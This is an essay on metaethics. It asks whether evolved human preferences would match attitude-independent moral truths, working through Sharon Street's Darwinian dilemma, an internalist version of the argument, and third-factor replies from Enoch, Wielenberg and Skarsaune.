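# Would Human Preferences Match the Moral Truth? Evolutionary Contingency and Internalist Moral Realism

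## What it would mean for human preferences to match the correct values

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. Some metaethicists think there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, we can ask whether human beings want what they should want according to those truths. Suppose that bees rather than primates had become the intelligent species on Earth, and that they cared above all for the hive and very little for any single bee. Would those bees be closer to the moral truth than we are, or further from it?

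The case derives from Charles Darwin, and the philosopher Sharon Street later used the same idea to pose a dilemma for anyone who believes in moral truth. Evolution would have given both us and the bees our starting preferences, without either of us choosing them. The *correct values* are those an agent should hold according to the moral truth, if there is one. Human preferences *match* them when the two agree, in whole or in part. Whether a match is likely, and whether it would be luck, depends a good deal on how one defines "moral truth", "grasping" a truth, and "preferences".

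### Moral realism and its rivals

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes towards them. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, a paper on whether realists must expect people to agree, divides this view into three claims: moral judgements can be true or false, at least some are true, and their truth does not depend on human perceptions, attitudes or practices. On this view, if torturing someone for fun is wrong, it would stay wrong even if everybody came to enjoy watching it, and it would be wrong for bees who had never felt any objection to it.

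Anti-realists reject at least one component of moral realism. Expressivists hold that a moral sentence expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and describes nothing. Error theorists think that moral sentences are descriptions but that nothing in the world fits them, much as nothing fits descriptions of unicorns. Constructivists hold that what is valuable for an agent follows from that agent's own evaluative standpoint. They can allow that moral claims are true, but not that they are true independently of any standpoint, so the bees and the humans may both be right, each by their own standpoint.

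Realists also disagree about what moral facts are. Naturalists think they are facts that ordinary inquiry can study, such as facts about pleasure, suffering or need. A naturalist who identified goodness with happiness would settle the question about the bees by finding out whose preferences, when acted on, produce more happiness. Non-naturalists think someone could know everything about the happiness of the hive and still have to ask whether that happiness is good.

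### Three claims that share the name "internalism"

People who judge that they ought to do something usually feel some pull towards doing it, and the pull changes when the judgement does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of a person who thinks it right to keep a promise rather than help a stranger in need, and then changes her mind. Ordinarily she stops feeling moved to keep the promise and becomes motivated to help. Almost everyone in the debate accepts this as a description of normal people, but they disagree about why it happens.

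*Motivational internalism*, as Danielle Bromwich (2013) states it, is the view that if I sincerely judge that I morally ought to do something, then necessarily I will be motivated to do it. Internalists today mean only that I will have some motivation, which a stronger desire may outweigh and which depression or weakness of will may defeat. The thesis applies to true and false judgements alike, so a bee that sincerely judged that it ought to let a sick hive-mate die would be motivated to let it die, whether or not the judgement was correct. The thesis doesn't require moral truths, and expressivists find it especially easy to accept because they think a moral judgement is a kind of desire or approval, which motivates by its nature.

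*Motivational externalists* deny this necessary link. On their view, a moral judgement moves a person only in combination with some desire, and the link between the two is contingent, though it may rest on deep features of human nature. The standard example is the amoralist, who judges that an act is wrong, understands what she is saying, and does not care at all. Externalists think such people are possible and, as Bromwich reports, point to psychopaths and people with depression as everyday cases. Internalists usually answer that the amoralist either lacks competence with moral concepts or is not sincere. R. M. Hare, for example, argued that she uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong, like an unrepentant criminal who feigns remorse and tells the judge he knows he did "wrong".

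The best-known argument for internalism comes from Michael Smith. Suppose that Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic, loses an argument and comes to believe that abortion is permissible. We expect her to lose the urge to protest. An internalist can explain this from the nature of moral judgement alone. Smith argued that an externalist has to assume Jones has a standing desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. He thought this a poor picture of a good person, who cares about other people's welfare directly and not as a means of being moral. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, an externalist, replied that a desire to be moral can exist alongside direct concern for others, and may help to produce it. The reply seems fair for human beings. But if moral judgements move us because we happen to have a desire to be moral, then the bees, if they evolved without that desire, could know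 every moral truth and not change at all.

A different thesis, *reasons internalism*, is about what an agent has reason to do. Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it, starting from the desires and other attitudes she already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* treats this thesis as separate from internalism about judgement, and warns that it has so many versions that "is reasons externalism correct?" has no single clear meaning. On Williams's version, a bee with nothing in its psychology that could lead it to care about strangers has no reason to help them, whether or not it knows about morality.

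The claim that matters most for the bees is that knowing the good is enough to make someone pursue it. This claim is older than the other two. The error theorist J. L. Mackie found it in Plato's *Republic*, where the philosopher-kings can hold unchecked power because they know the Form of the Good and so will pursue it. Mackie wrote that such an objective good would have "to-be-pursuedness somehow built into it". Anyone acquainted with it would seek it, and this would not depend on how that person, or every person, happens to be constituted. Mackie thought that nothing in the world could be like that, which was one of his grounds for denying that there are moral facts.

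One can keep the central idea and drop the part about overruling every other desire. The result is moral realism plus the claim that a rational mind that grasps a moral truth is thereby moved by it. This report calls that view *internalist moral realism* for convenience, though the name isn't standard. Unlike motivational internalism, it starts from a truth that the mind has actually grasped, and it covers every rational mind, whatever its evolutionary history. Realists can consistently reject it and hold that some highly intelligent creatures would understand the moral facts without being moved by them.

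The Humean theory of motivation also poses a challenge to the view, because it holds that no belief can motivate anyone without a desire. Its defenders argue that a belief aims to fit the world while a desire aims to make the world fit it, so one state can hardly do both. If they are right, grasping a moral truth will move a bee only if the bee also has a suitable desire, and the origin of that desire would need explaining. Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon, among others, reject the Humean theory and hold that moral belief can motivate by itself. Smith accepts the theory and relies instead on the claim that fully rational agents would converge in what they desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Humeanism is probably still the dominant view, and it is unclear whether the dispute is about concepts, psychological facts, or larger theories of agency.

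### How many philosophers hold these views

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, and 1,785 of them completed the questionnaire. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62.1% of those who answered the question on metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26.1% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. A smaller group of about a thousand answered a finer question about morality. Of these, 31.6% favoured naturalist realism, 26.6% non-naturalism, 20.8% constructivism, 10.6% expressivism and 5.3% error theory. (Respondents could endorse more than one answer.)

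Opinion on moral motivation is much more even, with 41.0% for internalism and 39.3% for externalism. A fifth of the respondents skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough to answer. The detailed results in PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* show that, of those who did answer, another 11.7% were undecided and 6.3% found the question too unclear. They also show that externalism has overtaken internalism in comparable departments since PhilPapers' 2009 survey, rising from 29.8% to 33.2% while internalism fell from 34.9% to 29.6%.

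We can't tell from these numbers how many philosophers are internalist moral realists. If the same people had answered both questions, the share accepting both realism and internalism could be anywhere between about 3% and 41%. Some who accept both will mean only that moral judgements motivate, not that the moral truth would motivate every rational mind.

### What it would take for bees and humans to converge

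*Moral convergence* means that different minds come to hold the same values as they learn and reason more. For intelligent bees and human beings to converge on the correct values, and to live by them, three claims would all have to hold:

- There are moral truths.
- Sufficiently capable minds would find them.
- Finding them moves a mind strongly enough to change what it does.

An essay in Nautilus combines all of these in a single question about whether science leaves room for moral truths and whether we could "be in a position to know such truths and be stably motivated" to live by them. Each can fail while the others hold, but they are easy to confuse because a person who believes in moral truth often pictures it as something that a clever enough mind would notice and then obey.

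Moral realism holds that moral truths exist, which doesn't imply that anyone can know them. Most realists also think we can know some of them, but *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* lists this as an extra claim, outside the three components of realism. There might be moral facts that no evolved mind can detect. Motivational internalism doesn't help us discover moral facts, because false judgements motivate just as true ones do. Bees with false moral beliefs would act on them with as much conviction as bees with true ones, and if two species held different false beliefs, their consciences would make their preferences diverge.

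Internalism does help with the step from finding the moral truth to acting on it, but it guarantees only some motivation, however weak. A bee that realized it ought to spare a rival hive might feel slightly reluctant and attack anyway. Plato's philosopher-kings would not have this problem, since the motivation from their knowledge outweighs every contrary inclination, but contemporary philosophers have uniformly rejected the idea that moral knowledge motivates that strongly. Even an internalist therefore needs a further argument about how strong moral motivation is compared with a creature's other desires, and whether it lasts.

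Some people expect that the moral truth would not move them at all. Brian Tomasik, in *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, writes that if someone published the moral truth in a book, he would read it out of interest but would not feel obligated to follow it, and would go on doing what he is most emotionally moved to do. Tomasik thinks that moral realism is confused, so he is predicting how he would respond to a situation he doesn't expect to meet. An internalist can also answer that accepting a sentence from an authoritative book is not the same as judging for oneself that one ought to act, and that Tomasik would be using "moral truth" in Hare's inverted-commas sense. That may be right, but it makes a moral truth harder to grasp, because a bee could then learn everything in the book and still not count as having found the moral truth. The answer replaces a doubt about whether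 the moral truth would motivate us with a doubt about whether we would discover it, so it makes convergence no more likely.

### Which preferences, and how close a match

Human preferences can mean *present preferences*, which are what people now want and approve of, or *reflective preferences*, which are what people would want after long, well-informed and coherent reflection. The two may differ. Suppose the correct values give an animal's pain the same weight as equal pain in a human being. Most people's present preferences do not match these values, since they give the animal's pain much less weight. If long reflection would lead people to give both equal weight, their reflective preferences would match. If reflection would only make people more confident that human pain matters more, neither their present nor their reflective preferences would match.

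Reflection could also lead people from a correct view to an incorrect one, perhaps because they value a tidy theory over a sound reaction to a case. So the assumption that reflective preferences match the correct values more closely needs support from the claim that capable minds would find the moral truth.

A match can also be full or partial. Humans and bees might both be right that pain is bad, while only humans are right about what parents owe their children and only bees are right about sharing food. Or both might recognise everything that matters but weigh it wrongly. A full match would be far more surprising than a partial one, and much less may depend on it. Partial matches also complicate the opening question, because if each species is right where the other is wrong, there may be no fact about which is nearer the moral truth, unless that truth also determines how much each mistake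 counts. Some differences between the species would not be mistakes. If the correct values include relieving suffering, and bees and humans suffer from different things, the same values require different acts.

### How natural selection shapes preferences

Animals of one species differ in what they seek and avoid, and they inherit some of these differences. If animals with a certain disposition leave more surviving offspring than those without it, the disposition becomes more common in the next generation. Over many generations, this can produce strong and nearly universal preferences, such as an aversion to injury or a special concern for one's own young. A disposition's effect on reproduction depends on how the animal lives, so different ways of life can favour different dispositions. Most worker honeybees never reproduce, and their genes reach the next generation mainly through relatives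 in the hive. A readiness to die defending the hive can therefore spread among bees, even though it would soon disappear among solitary animals.

It is less clear how far this account extends to morality. A basic question in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* is whether our capacity to be moved by judgements about how people ought to act is itself an adaptation, which spread because it helped our ancestors to hold together and cooperate. If it is, governing behaviour by moral judgement is part of evolved human nature, rather than something culture added to an amoral animal. Either way, the capacity is distinct from the particular norms that people adopt with it. *Better than Our Nature?*, a paper on evolution and moral realism, argues that present moral norms have gone well beyond anything for which selection shaped our moral dispositions, much as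 modern science has gone beyond the problems for which selection shaped our intelligence. Selection on our primate ancestors explains at most part of what people now want, along with upbringing, culture and argument, and it may well explain more of the fear of pain than of an opinion about foreign aid.

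## The argument that a match would be a coincidence

Natural selection poses a problem for moral realists if it gave us our most basic preferences, could have given us quite different ones, and worked independently of the moral truth. It doesn't have to explain everything people want. Writers who argue that our preferences could have been different usually imagine another species with a conscience.

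### Other species with a conscience

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man, and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871), thought that a bee or any other social animal would gain some feeling of right and wrong if its intellect became as active as ours, but he did not think it would share our conscience. He compared this to the sense of beauty, which various animals have even though they admire very different things. He imagined, as an extreme case, human beings reared under exactly the same conditions as hive bees. Unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and no one would think of interfering.

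The people in this story have duties and feel bound by them, so they fit motivational internalism as well as we do. A sister who spared her brother would presumably feel guilty. A realist can accept the whole story and add that the sisters' consciences are mistaken. But the sisters, reasoning from those consciences, would say the same about ours, and it isn't obvious what reason the realist could give for favouring our side. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for making the brutal behaviour of bees moral. Her objection confuses what the sisters would think right with what is right, though it makes more sense if one suspects that Darwin's theory leaves no difference between the two.

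In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson suggested that an intelligent alien species could evolve a code that its members considered moral and that humans would find repugnant. Darwin had drawn no conclusion about moral truth, but Ruse and Wilson argued that the growing biological understanding of moral reasoning makes it harder to believe in an independent ethical truth. In 1985 they had already called ethics an illusion that selection put in place to make us cooperate well, in a line that heads Ruse's later chapter, *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* (2009).

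Ruse raises the problem in the title of his 1985 essay, *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* A realist will want to answer yes, at least if the act does the same kind of harm there to the same kind of creature. But if morality is only an adaptation of one primate species, we can't answer the question without knowing what the Andromedans are like.

Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, asks us to imagine that we had evolved differently. If we had evolved more like lions, men would often feel that the situation demanded killing children who were not their own, and the mothers would not hold it against them and would soon welcome their advances. If we had evolved more like bonobos, we would feel that all kinds of circumstances called for sex with all kinds of partners. If we had evolved more like the social insects, we might care overwhelmingly about the community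 and see our own survival as good only so far as it helped others. She thinks our considered moral judgements would also have differed in each case, loosely following these differences in feeling.

All of her animals live in groups, and solitary animals would widen the range of possible values further. An intelligent lobster, descended from animals that never cared for their young after hatching, might see no more reason to feed its own offspring than a stranger's, and might find the human attachment to family hard to understand.

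Some philosophers doubt that a moral bee could exist. Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, accepts Darwin's view that our moral system comes from an evolved capacity, but argues that the radically different alien morality of Ruse and Wilson is impossible. Erik Wielenberg, a moral realist whose reply to Street appears in IEET's *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?*, suggests that a moralising species needs an evolutionary path quite unlike that of lions or bonobos. He finds social insects so different from us that it is hard to tell whether the laws of nature would permit Street's scenario. If they are right, the range of possible moralities is narrower than the examples suggest, and a match would be less of a coincidence, though it could still be a large one. The argument needs only that beings capable of moral thought, such as somewhat altered primates,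 could have had rather different basic preferences.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street turns these possibilities into an argument against realism. She makes it conditional on her account of the evolutionary facts being roughly right, and she is more confident of the outline than of the details. Her premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. She doesn't deny that culture, chance and reasoning have influenced it too.

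She begins with how some values would keep a creature from reproducing. A creature that treated danger to its life as a reason for doing something would run off cliffs and seek out its predators, and would soon die out along with its values. She then lists judgements that people make across times and cultures, such as that we have reason to do what promotes our survival, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, that someone who treats us well deserves good treatment in return, and that someone who harms us on purpose deserves shunning or punishment. People could conceivably hold the reverse of each, for instance that a person's kindness is a reason to hurt him or that we should punish altruists. But our deep and widespread judgements are instead the ones that would have helped our ancestors leave descendants. Chimpanzees, too, seem to feel some pull towards helping a chimpanzee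 that has groomed them or shared its food.

Selection acts only on heritable traits, and Street thinks it implausible that anyone inherits a belief such as "one ought to help those who help you". On her account, our ancestors inherited a simpler, unreflective tendency to experience one thing as calling for another, like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks. Language and considered judgement came much later and built on these tendencies. People can notice a tendency in themselves and decide to fight it. Street claims only that if the tendencies had been very different, most of our judgements would have been too. The further a norm goes beyond anything selection favoured, the less we can infer about it from her premise.

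A realist has to say how selection's influence on our values relates to the moral truth, and one option is to deny any relation. Street argues that selection would then be like the wind and tides acting on a boat whose owner wants to reach Bermuda. The boat might wash up there, but creatures could conceivably hold a huge range of values, and forces unrelated to the truth would lead us to the correct ones only by chance. Most of our evaluative judgements would then probably be wrong, including ones that no realist wants to give up.

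The natural answer is that reasoning might correct for evolution's influence on our values, since people have reasoned about how to live for thousands of years. Street agrees that reasoning has changed our values a great deal. But she replies that we can assess some of our values only by relying on others, so if all of them came from a source unrelated to the truth, the values we rely on to assess the rest did too. How much this reply proves depends on what reasoning can do.

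The realist can instead claim that selection and the moral truth are related. Perhaps it helped our ancestors to see what they had reason to do, and selection favoured those who saw it best. Street calls this the *tracking account*. Derek Parfit, a leading non-naturalist, suggested something similar. He thought that selection may have given us the ability to respond to reasons, just as it made cheetahs fast and gave giraffes long necks. On this view, a match between our values and the moral truth is no more mysterious than a match between where we see nearby trees and where they are.

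### Why Street prefers the adaptive link

The tracking account is a scientific hypothesis about why certain judgements spread, so it has to be weighed against other hypotheses. Street's alternative is the *adaptive link account*. Take the judgement that parents should care for their children. According to the tracking account, it spread because it is true and recognising its truth helped our ancestors to reproduce. According to the adaptive link account, it spread because parents who made it tended to look after their children, so more of those children survived. Like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, the judgement connects a circumstance with a useful response, but it does so by making the response feel called for.

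Street thinks her account is clearly better. It is simpler, because it doesn't mention independent moral truths, and it makes clear how the judgement helped. An animal that notices a fire or a predator is more likely to escape it. But many other truths are useless to most animals. Sensing very low-frequency electromagnetic waves, for example, would use energy without benefiting them. Irreducible moral facts pose no physical danger, so a non-naturalist who accepts the tracking account still has to explain how noticing them helped anyone reproduce.

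Her remaining reason is that the adaptive link explains more of what we observe. People have a strong tendency to treat members of their own group better than outsiders, though many of us now think that being an outsider is no good reason for being treated worse. The adaptive link explains this tendency because those who had it helped relatives and people likely to repay them. A realist who rejects the tendency can hardly explain it by saying that our ancestors saw that it was correct. The adaptive link also explains why people don't make certain possible judgements, such as that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it, since these would have been useless or harmful. The tracking account explains their absence only by saying that they are false. It also leaves an odd coincidence unexplained, because the truths it posits are very often the same judgements that selection would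 have favoured whether or not they were true.

The appeal to simplicity is probably the least persuasive part of this argument. Most realists believe in moral truths for reasons unrelated to biology, so it isn't very surprising that a biological theory doesn't mention those truths. The point about favouring one's own group is harder to answer. If selection produced that tendency without moral truth playing any role, a realist needs some reason to think that truth did play a role when selection produced the judgements she still accepts.

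A naturalist realist may think she can explain a match. If goodness is happiness, then moral facts are ordinary facts, and evolved creatures might well be good at detecting them. Street answers that the same problem arises for the judgement that goodness is happiness and not, say, the survival of the hive. Selection influenced the attitudes we rely on when we make that judgement, so we can ask again whether its influence had anything to do with the truth. Some naturalists avoid this by holding that our attitudes determine which natural facts the word "good" refers to. Street counts them as anti-realists. On their view, humans who call happiness good and bees who call the hive's survival good would mean different things by the word, and neither would be mistaken.

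The argument has a gap, though. Street claims that any realist who asserts a relation between natural selection and moral truth has to accept the tracking account. According to Harvard University's *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a set of notes for a philosophy course, this claim depends on using "tracking" in two senses. The broad sense is only that selection tended to push our judgements towards the truth. The narrow sense adds that it did so because making true judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce. Her scientific objections count against the narrow claim. A realist could accept the broad claim alone if some third factor made certain judgements both useful and true, and a popular family of realist replies argues this way.

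The argument also would not refute realism even if every step worked. According to the Harvard University notes, it shows that either there are no attitude-independent truths about value, or there are some and we are mostly wrong about them. Street cannot believe that we are so widely mistaken, so she rejects independent truths and adopts constructivism. Someone who found it easier to believe that most of our moral judgements are false could accept all of her reasoning and remain a realist.

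The debunker also uses motivational internalism in the dilemma. A judgement can affect how many children a person has only by affecting what she does, so Street assumes internalism about judgements of conclusive reason. The Harvard notes contain the objection that internalism alone is not enough, since the motivation it guarantees might be too small for selection to act on. The notes also include the question of why we did not simply evolve the motivations, without the judgements. The first objection looks easy to meet, because Street needs only the claim that such judgements usually moved our ancestors fairly strongly, which externalists can accept as a fact about human psychology. The second is more awkward for her, because it leaves part of our moral psychology unexplained, but it does not support the tracking account.

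The argument may not depend on evolution. The Harvard University notes describe an alien investigator who came into existence five minutes ago with a full set of values. She could ask why those values, out of all the ones she might have had, should be correct. If her question is as good as ours, evolution matters to the argument mainly as the best available account of where our values came from. The difficulty arises whenever a mind's values and the moral truth have different sources.

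### The version for internalist moral realists

Street's argument puts moral knowledge in doubt. Someone who accepts internalist moral realism and thinks well of reason may be unworried by it. She may believe that humans would find the moral truth eventually, that bees and lobsters would find it too if they were clever enough, and that finding it would change what all of them want. The coincidence then turns up somewhere else:

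1. There is one moral truth, and it sets the same correct values for every rational mind.
2. A rational mind that grasps the moral truth comes to hold the correct values.
3. Intelligent bees, lobsters and primates would all grasp the moral truth if they reasoned well for long enough.
4. So they would all end with the same values (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. Evolution would have started them with very different basic preferences.
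6. Sets of preferences that are far apart cannot all be close to the same values.
7. So some of these species, perhaps all, would start far from the correct values (from 4, 5 and 6).
8. Nothing about primates singles them out as a species that starts close.
9. So we have no good reason to expect present human preferences to be close to the correct values, and if they are close, we were lucky.

The second premise is stronger than internalist moral realism, which guarantees only some moral motivation. The full conclusion in step 4 also requires the assumption that moral motivation eventually outweighs competing motivations.

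The sixth premise is close to a fact of geometry. Suppose, generously, that we could measure the distance between two sets of values, and that the values of humans and bees lie a distance *D* apart. Any route from one to the other that passes through the correct values is at least as long as the direct one:

distance(humans, truth) + distance(truth, bees) ≥ *D*

Humans and bees therefore cannot both be less than *D*/2 from the truth. With yes-or-no questions, this follows without geometry, because whenever humans and bees give opposite answers, exactly one of them is wrong. If three species are each at least *D* apart from one another, at most one of them is less than *D*/2 from the truth.

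The eighth premise is better read as a challenge than as a claim about probability. A person who thinks that primates started in the right place has to explain what about them put them there. She can't just point out that human values seem correct to her, because our values would seem correct to us wherever we had started, just as the lobster's would to the lobster. Nor does it follow that the chance of its being us is at most one in three. That assumes each species is equally likely to have started in the right place, and we could make the figure as low as we liked by imagining more species.

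This argument applies only where the species differ. If bees, lobsters and primates all began with an aversion to injury, premises 5 to 8 give no reason to think the aversion is a mistake. Street's argument still applies to it, because selection could have given every species the same false belief. A realist who wants to defend a core of values that all intelligent species would share has therefore answered the internalist version for those values, but must still answer Street's.

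Present human preferences are unlikely to be close to the correct values if there is a single set of correct values, evolution could have given intelligent species very different starting preferences, and nothing favours primates. An externalist can accept all of this, so internalism contributes less to the conclusion than one might expect. Internalism does affect whether the mismatch would last. Moral learning would remove it if the second premise is true, whereas it could persist through any amount of learning if externalism is true.

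So the argument casts doubt on a match between present preferences and correct values much more than on eventual moral knowledge. It could hardly show that we will never know the moral truth, because its third premise is that we would know it if we reasoned well enough. Our reflective preferences would then match the correct values, however badly we had started. But if grasping the moral truth gives a rational mind the correct values, and our values are now far from correct, then either we are not being very rational or there is a lot of moral truth we have not yet grasped.

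Street's argument and this one are hard to accept together. If Street is right that reasoning only tests evolved values against other evolved values, then we have no reason to expect reasoning to lead bees and humans to the same values, and the third premise fails. In that case, eventual moral knowledge is in danger as well. The internalist version is for people who trust reasoning more than Street does, and it implies that reasoning may have to change our preferences a great deal before they match the moral truth.

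We can't easily imagine how far human preferences might be from the moral truth. Tomasik asks readers to suppose that objective morality commanded only that they eat live human babies. He thinks that people born into a world where everyone knew this would probably regard objective morality as an evil to eliminate. By the second premise, a rational person who grasped the command would want to obey it. Most people who hear this will conclude either that morality could not command such a thing or that knowing about the command would not move them. To say that it would not move them is to reject internalism. The first response is probably correct, but anyone who gives it is using a present human preference as evidence about the moral truth, and according to the argument we have no reason to trust those preferences. A realist who wants to rule out the command has to explain why this preference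 is trustworthy when so many others might not be.

### An illustration with ten questions

An invented example helps show how much a match depends on a link between evolution and the moral truth. Suppose that morality consists of ten independent yes-or-no questions, such as whether we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that evolution has given us an answer to each. Suppose also that the correct answers have nothing to do with evolution, so that we have an even chance of being right on each. On average we would get five right, and the chance of getting all ten right would be (1/2)^10, or 1/1024.

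Now suppose some link to the truth guarantees six right answers and leaves the other four to chance. On average we get 6 + 4 × 1/2 = 8 right, and the chance of a perfect score is (1/2)^4, or 1/16.

| | No link to the truth | Six answers secured |
|---|---|---|
| Average number right | 5 | 8 |
| Chance of at least eight right | 56/1024 (about 5%) | 11/16 (about 69%) |
| Chance of all ten right | 1/1024 (about 0.1%) | 1/16 (about 6%) |

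Whether a match would be a coincidence therefore depends on how good a match the realist claims. Getting half the answers right needs no explanation, but it isn't much use, because someone who scores five can't tell which five are right. Most realists think we are right about well over half of the moral questions we feel sure of. A score of eight or more would be surprising without a link but normal with six answers secured, although a perfect score would still take luck.

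The even chance comes from using yes-or-no questions, and the real odds may be worse. Street stresses how many evaluative judgements are logically possible. If each question had ten possible answers, all equally likely to be correct, we would expect to get one right out of ten. Independence is also doubtful, because moral views are related. A species that favours its own group on one question will probably favour it on others, and the correct answers may be related too. With yes-or-no questions, we would still expect to get five right out of ten, but very high and very low scores would be more likely. If our answers had to be all right or all wrong, we would be equally likely to get all ten right or all ten wrong.

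The bees can take the same test. If no link exists and their answers are independent of ours, the two species will agree on five questions on average. If a link secures the same six answers for every intelligent species, they will agree on eight on average. Finding that an alien species shared most of our values would be some evidence for a link to the truth, but only some, since similar selection pressures could produce the same agreement with no moral truth involved. The realist needs a reason to think that some of the answers are secure, and an account of what secures them.

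## The reply that something explains the match

A realist can agree with Street that noticing moral truths never helped anyone to reproduce, and still deny that a match would be a coincidence, because something else might explain it. For example, a storm tends to follow when a barometer falls. Neither causes the other, but low air pressure explains both. In ethics, a *third factor* would be something that both shaped our moral beliefs and bears on the moral facts, and so explains why they agree. Some philosophers go further and suggest that the natural world is ordered towards what is good, so evolution was never likely to produce minds with badly mistaken values.

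### How a third factor works

Low pressure causes the reading and also causes the storm. Few realists think that anything *causes* it to be good to feed a hungry child. Feeding her is good because it keeps her alive, much as a figure is a square because of its sides and angles, which don't cause it to be one. Philosophers say that the act is good *in virtue of* keeping her alive. A third-factor argument uses this relation alongside causation:

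1. Feeding children keeps them alive.
2. Through natural selection, this fact helped to cause our belief that feeding children is good.
3. Survival is good, so feeding children is good in virtue of the same fact.
4. So our belief is true, and it is no accident that it is true.

Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, argues that Street's evolutionary argument looks troubling only if we think about causes and ignore what holds in virtue of what. He adds that Street can hardly forbid realists to use the in-virtue-of relation, because she uses it herself. She says constructivists escape the dilemma because, on their view, things are valuable in virtue of our attitudes.

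Biologists can support the first two steps, but step 3, that survival is good, is a moral claim, and no discovery about our ancestors could establish it. The argument is therefore no stronger than its third step, and realists have tried several moral claims in that step.

### Survival, rights and pleasure

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks realists' hardest task is to explain why our normative beliefs are correlated with truths that don't depend on us. He proposes a *pre-established harmony*, Leibniz's term for the view that God made mind and body always agree without ever affecting each other. Enoch relies on natural selection instead of God, and assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection tends to leave creatures believing that what helps them survive is good. If survival is good, whatever promotes it is good at least in that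 respect, so selection will have pushed beliefs in roughly the right direction.

Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, work through an argument of this kind for the belief that feeding one's children is good. In any situation that could easily have arisen, feeding children keeps them alive, and so is good. In any such situation selection would also favour parents who believe it is good, since the belief motivates them to do it. So we could not easily have been wrong. (The realist here relies on the same link between moral judgement and motivation that Street used against her.)

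If Enoch is right, we can trust our preferences for food, safety and medicine, and for the kinds of cooperation that keep people alive. His premise gives much less support to favouring kin. It supports the belief that my child's survival is good, but a stranger's survival is good too, and the premise doesn't rank one above the other. It also gives revenge only limited support. A reputation for taking revenge may have kept some of our ancestors alive by deterring attackers, and revenge would be good to that extent. But an avenger usually thinks the offender deserves to suffer whether or not anyone is deterred, and the premise doesn't support that belief.

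Another problem is that selection favours survival only as a means to spreading genes. When the two conflict, as they do for a worker bee that dies defending the hive, Enoch would need to say that spreading one's genes is good, but few people think they have a reason to leave as many descendants as possible.

According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, a summary by a critic who believes in God, Erik Wielenberg's third factor is a set of evolved cognitive faculties, such as reason, that spread because they were useful. Wielenberg reports wide agreement that, if there are rights at all, any creature with certain cognitive faculties has rights. A creature needs faculties of this sort to believe that it has rights, so if anyone has rights, any creature that believes it has them is correct. Similarly, nobody can falsely believe "I can think", because whatever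 makes someone able to believe it also makes it true.

Wielenberg's argument would vindicate our preference not to be killed or enslaved, and our resentment when someone tries. It would also support respect for others with the same faculties. But it doesn't settle what people have rights *to*. A man who thinks he has a right to his neighbour's land may be wrong, even though he uses the same faculties as a man who thinks he has a right to his own life. Having these faculties also gives no one a reason to put kin first, since strangers have them too. People who have wronged us also have them, and if that means they keep their rights, the argument counts against most revenge.

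Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, starts from the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad for the person who feels it. On his account, evolution influenced our values largely through what we enjoy. Ancestors who enjoyed nourishing food, sex, their children's welfare and good standing in the group pursued these things harder and left more offspring, who inherited the same pleasures. People then came to judge that the things they enjoyed were good. If pleasure is usually good, most of these judgements are true, because the pleasure a thing gives someone makes it good for her in at least one way.

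On Skarsaune's account, when creatures evolved to enjoy company, company became good for them and they came to value it at the same time. He doesn't claim that our ancestors detected value that was already there. Evolution determined only which things would be pleasant, and had no part in making pleasure good.

Skarsaune can vindicate more human preferences than Enoch can, because people enjoy many things that don't help them survive, such as opera and days at the beach. A mother who delights in her children's welfare is right that their welfare is good for her, but it doesn't follow that she owes more to them than to strangers. Revenge is an awkward case for Skarsaune because people often enjoy it. If pleasure is usually good for whoever feels it, then taking revenge is usually good for the avenger in one way. His explanation doesn't settle whether the other person's pain gives the avenger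 a reason to stop. It relies only on the claim that pain is bad for the sufferer, which he distinguishes from the claim that everyone has a reason to prevent it.

Skarsaune argues that the tendencies to answer ill with ill and to treat outsiders as less important influence us less strongly, and he doesn't try to vindicate them. Christian ethics rejects answering ill with ill, Nietzsche and some of his followers reject the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject the idea that outsiders count for less. By contrast, we can't help thinking that it is bad to starve or to break an arm. If he is right, evolution has influenced our beliefs most strongly where it led them towards the truth.

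This is probably the weakest part of his case. Someone can accept a doctrine that condemns revenge and still want revenge badly, so rejecting a belief doesn't show that someone has lost the preference. His examples also leave out the conviction that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. People hold that conviction very strongly, few moral traditions reject it, and the goodness of pleasure doesn't support it.

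Street expected realists to appeal to pain and doubted that the appeal could succeed. She asks whether a sensation counts as pain only if the creature that has it unreflectively takes it as a reason to make it stop. A realist who says no must allow that we might have enjoyed pain and sought it out, which seems absurd. A realist who says yes, Street argues, has admitted that the badness of pain depends on our evaluative attitudes. Skarsaune replies that she conflates four states: disliking a sensation, feeling moved to avoid it, believing that there is a reason to avoid it, and believing that it is bad. Pain can't require either belief, because animals without concepts can feel pain. It may well require dislike, but realists such as Nagel and Parfit never claimed that the badness of pain was independent of dislike.

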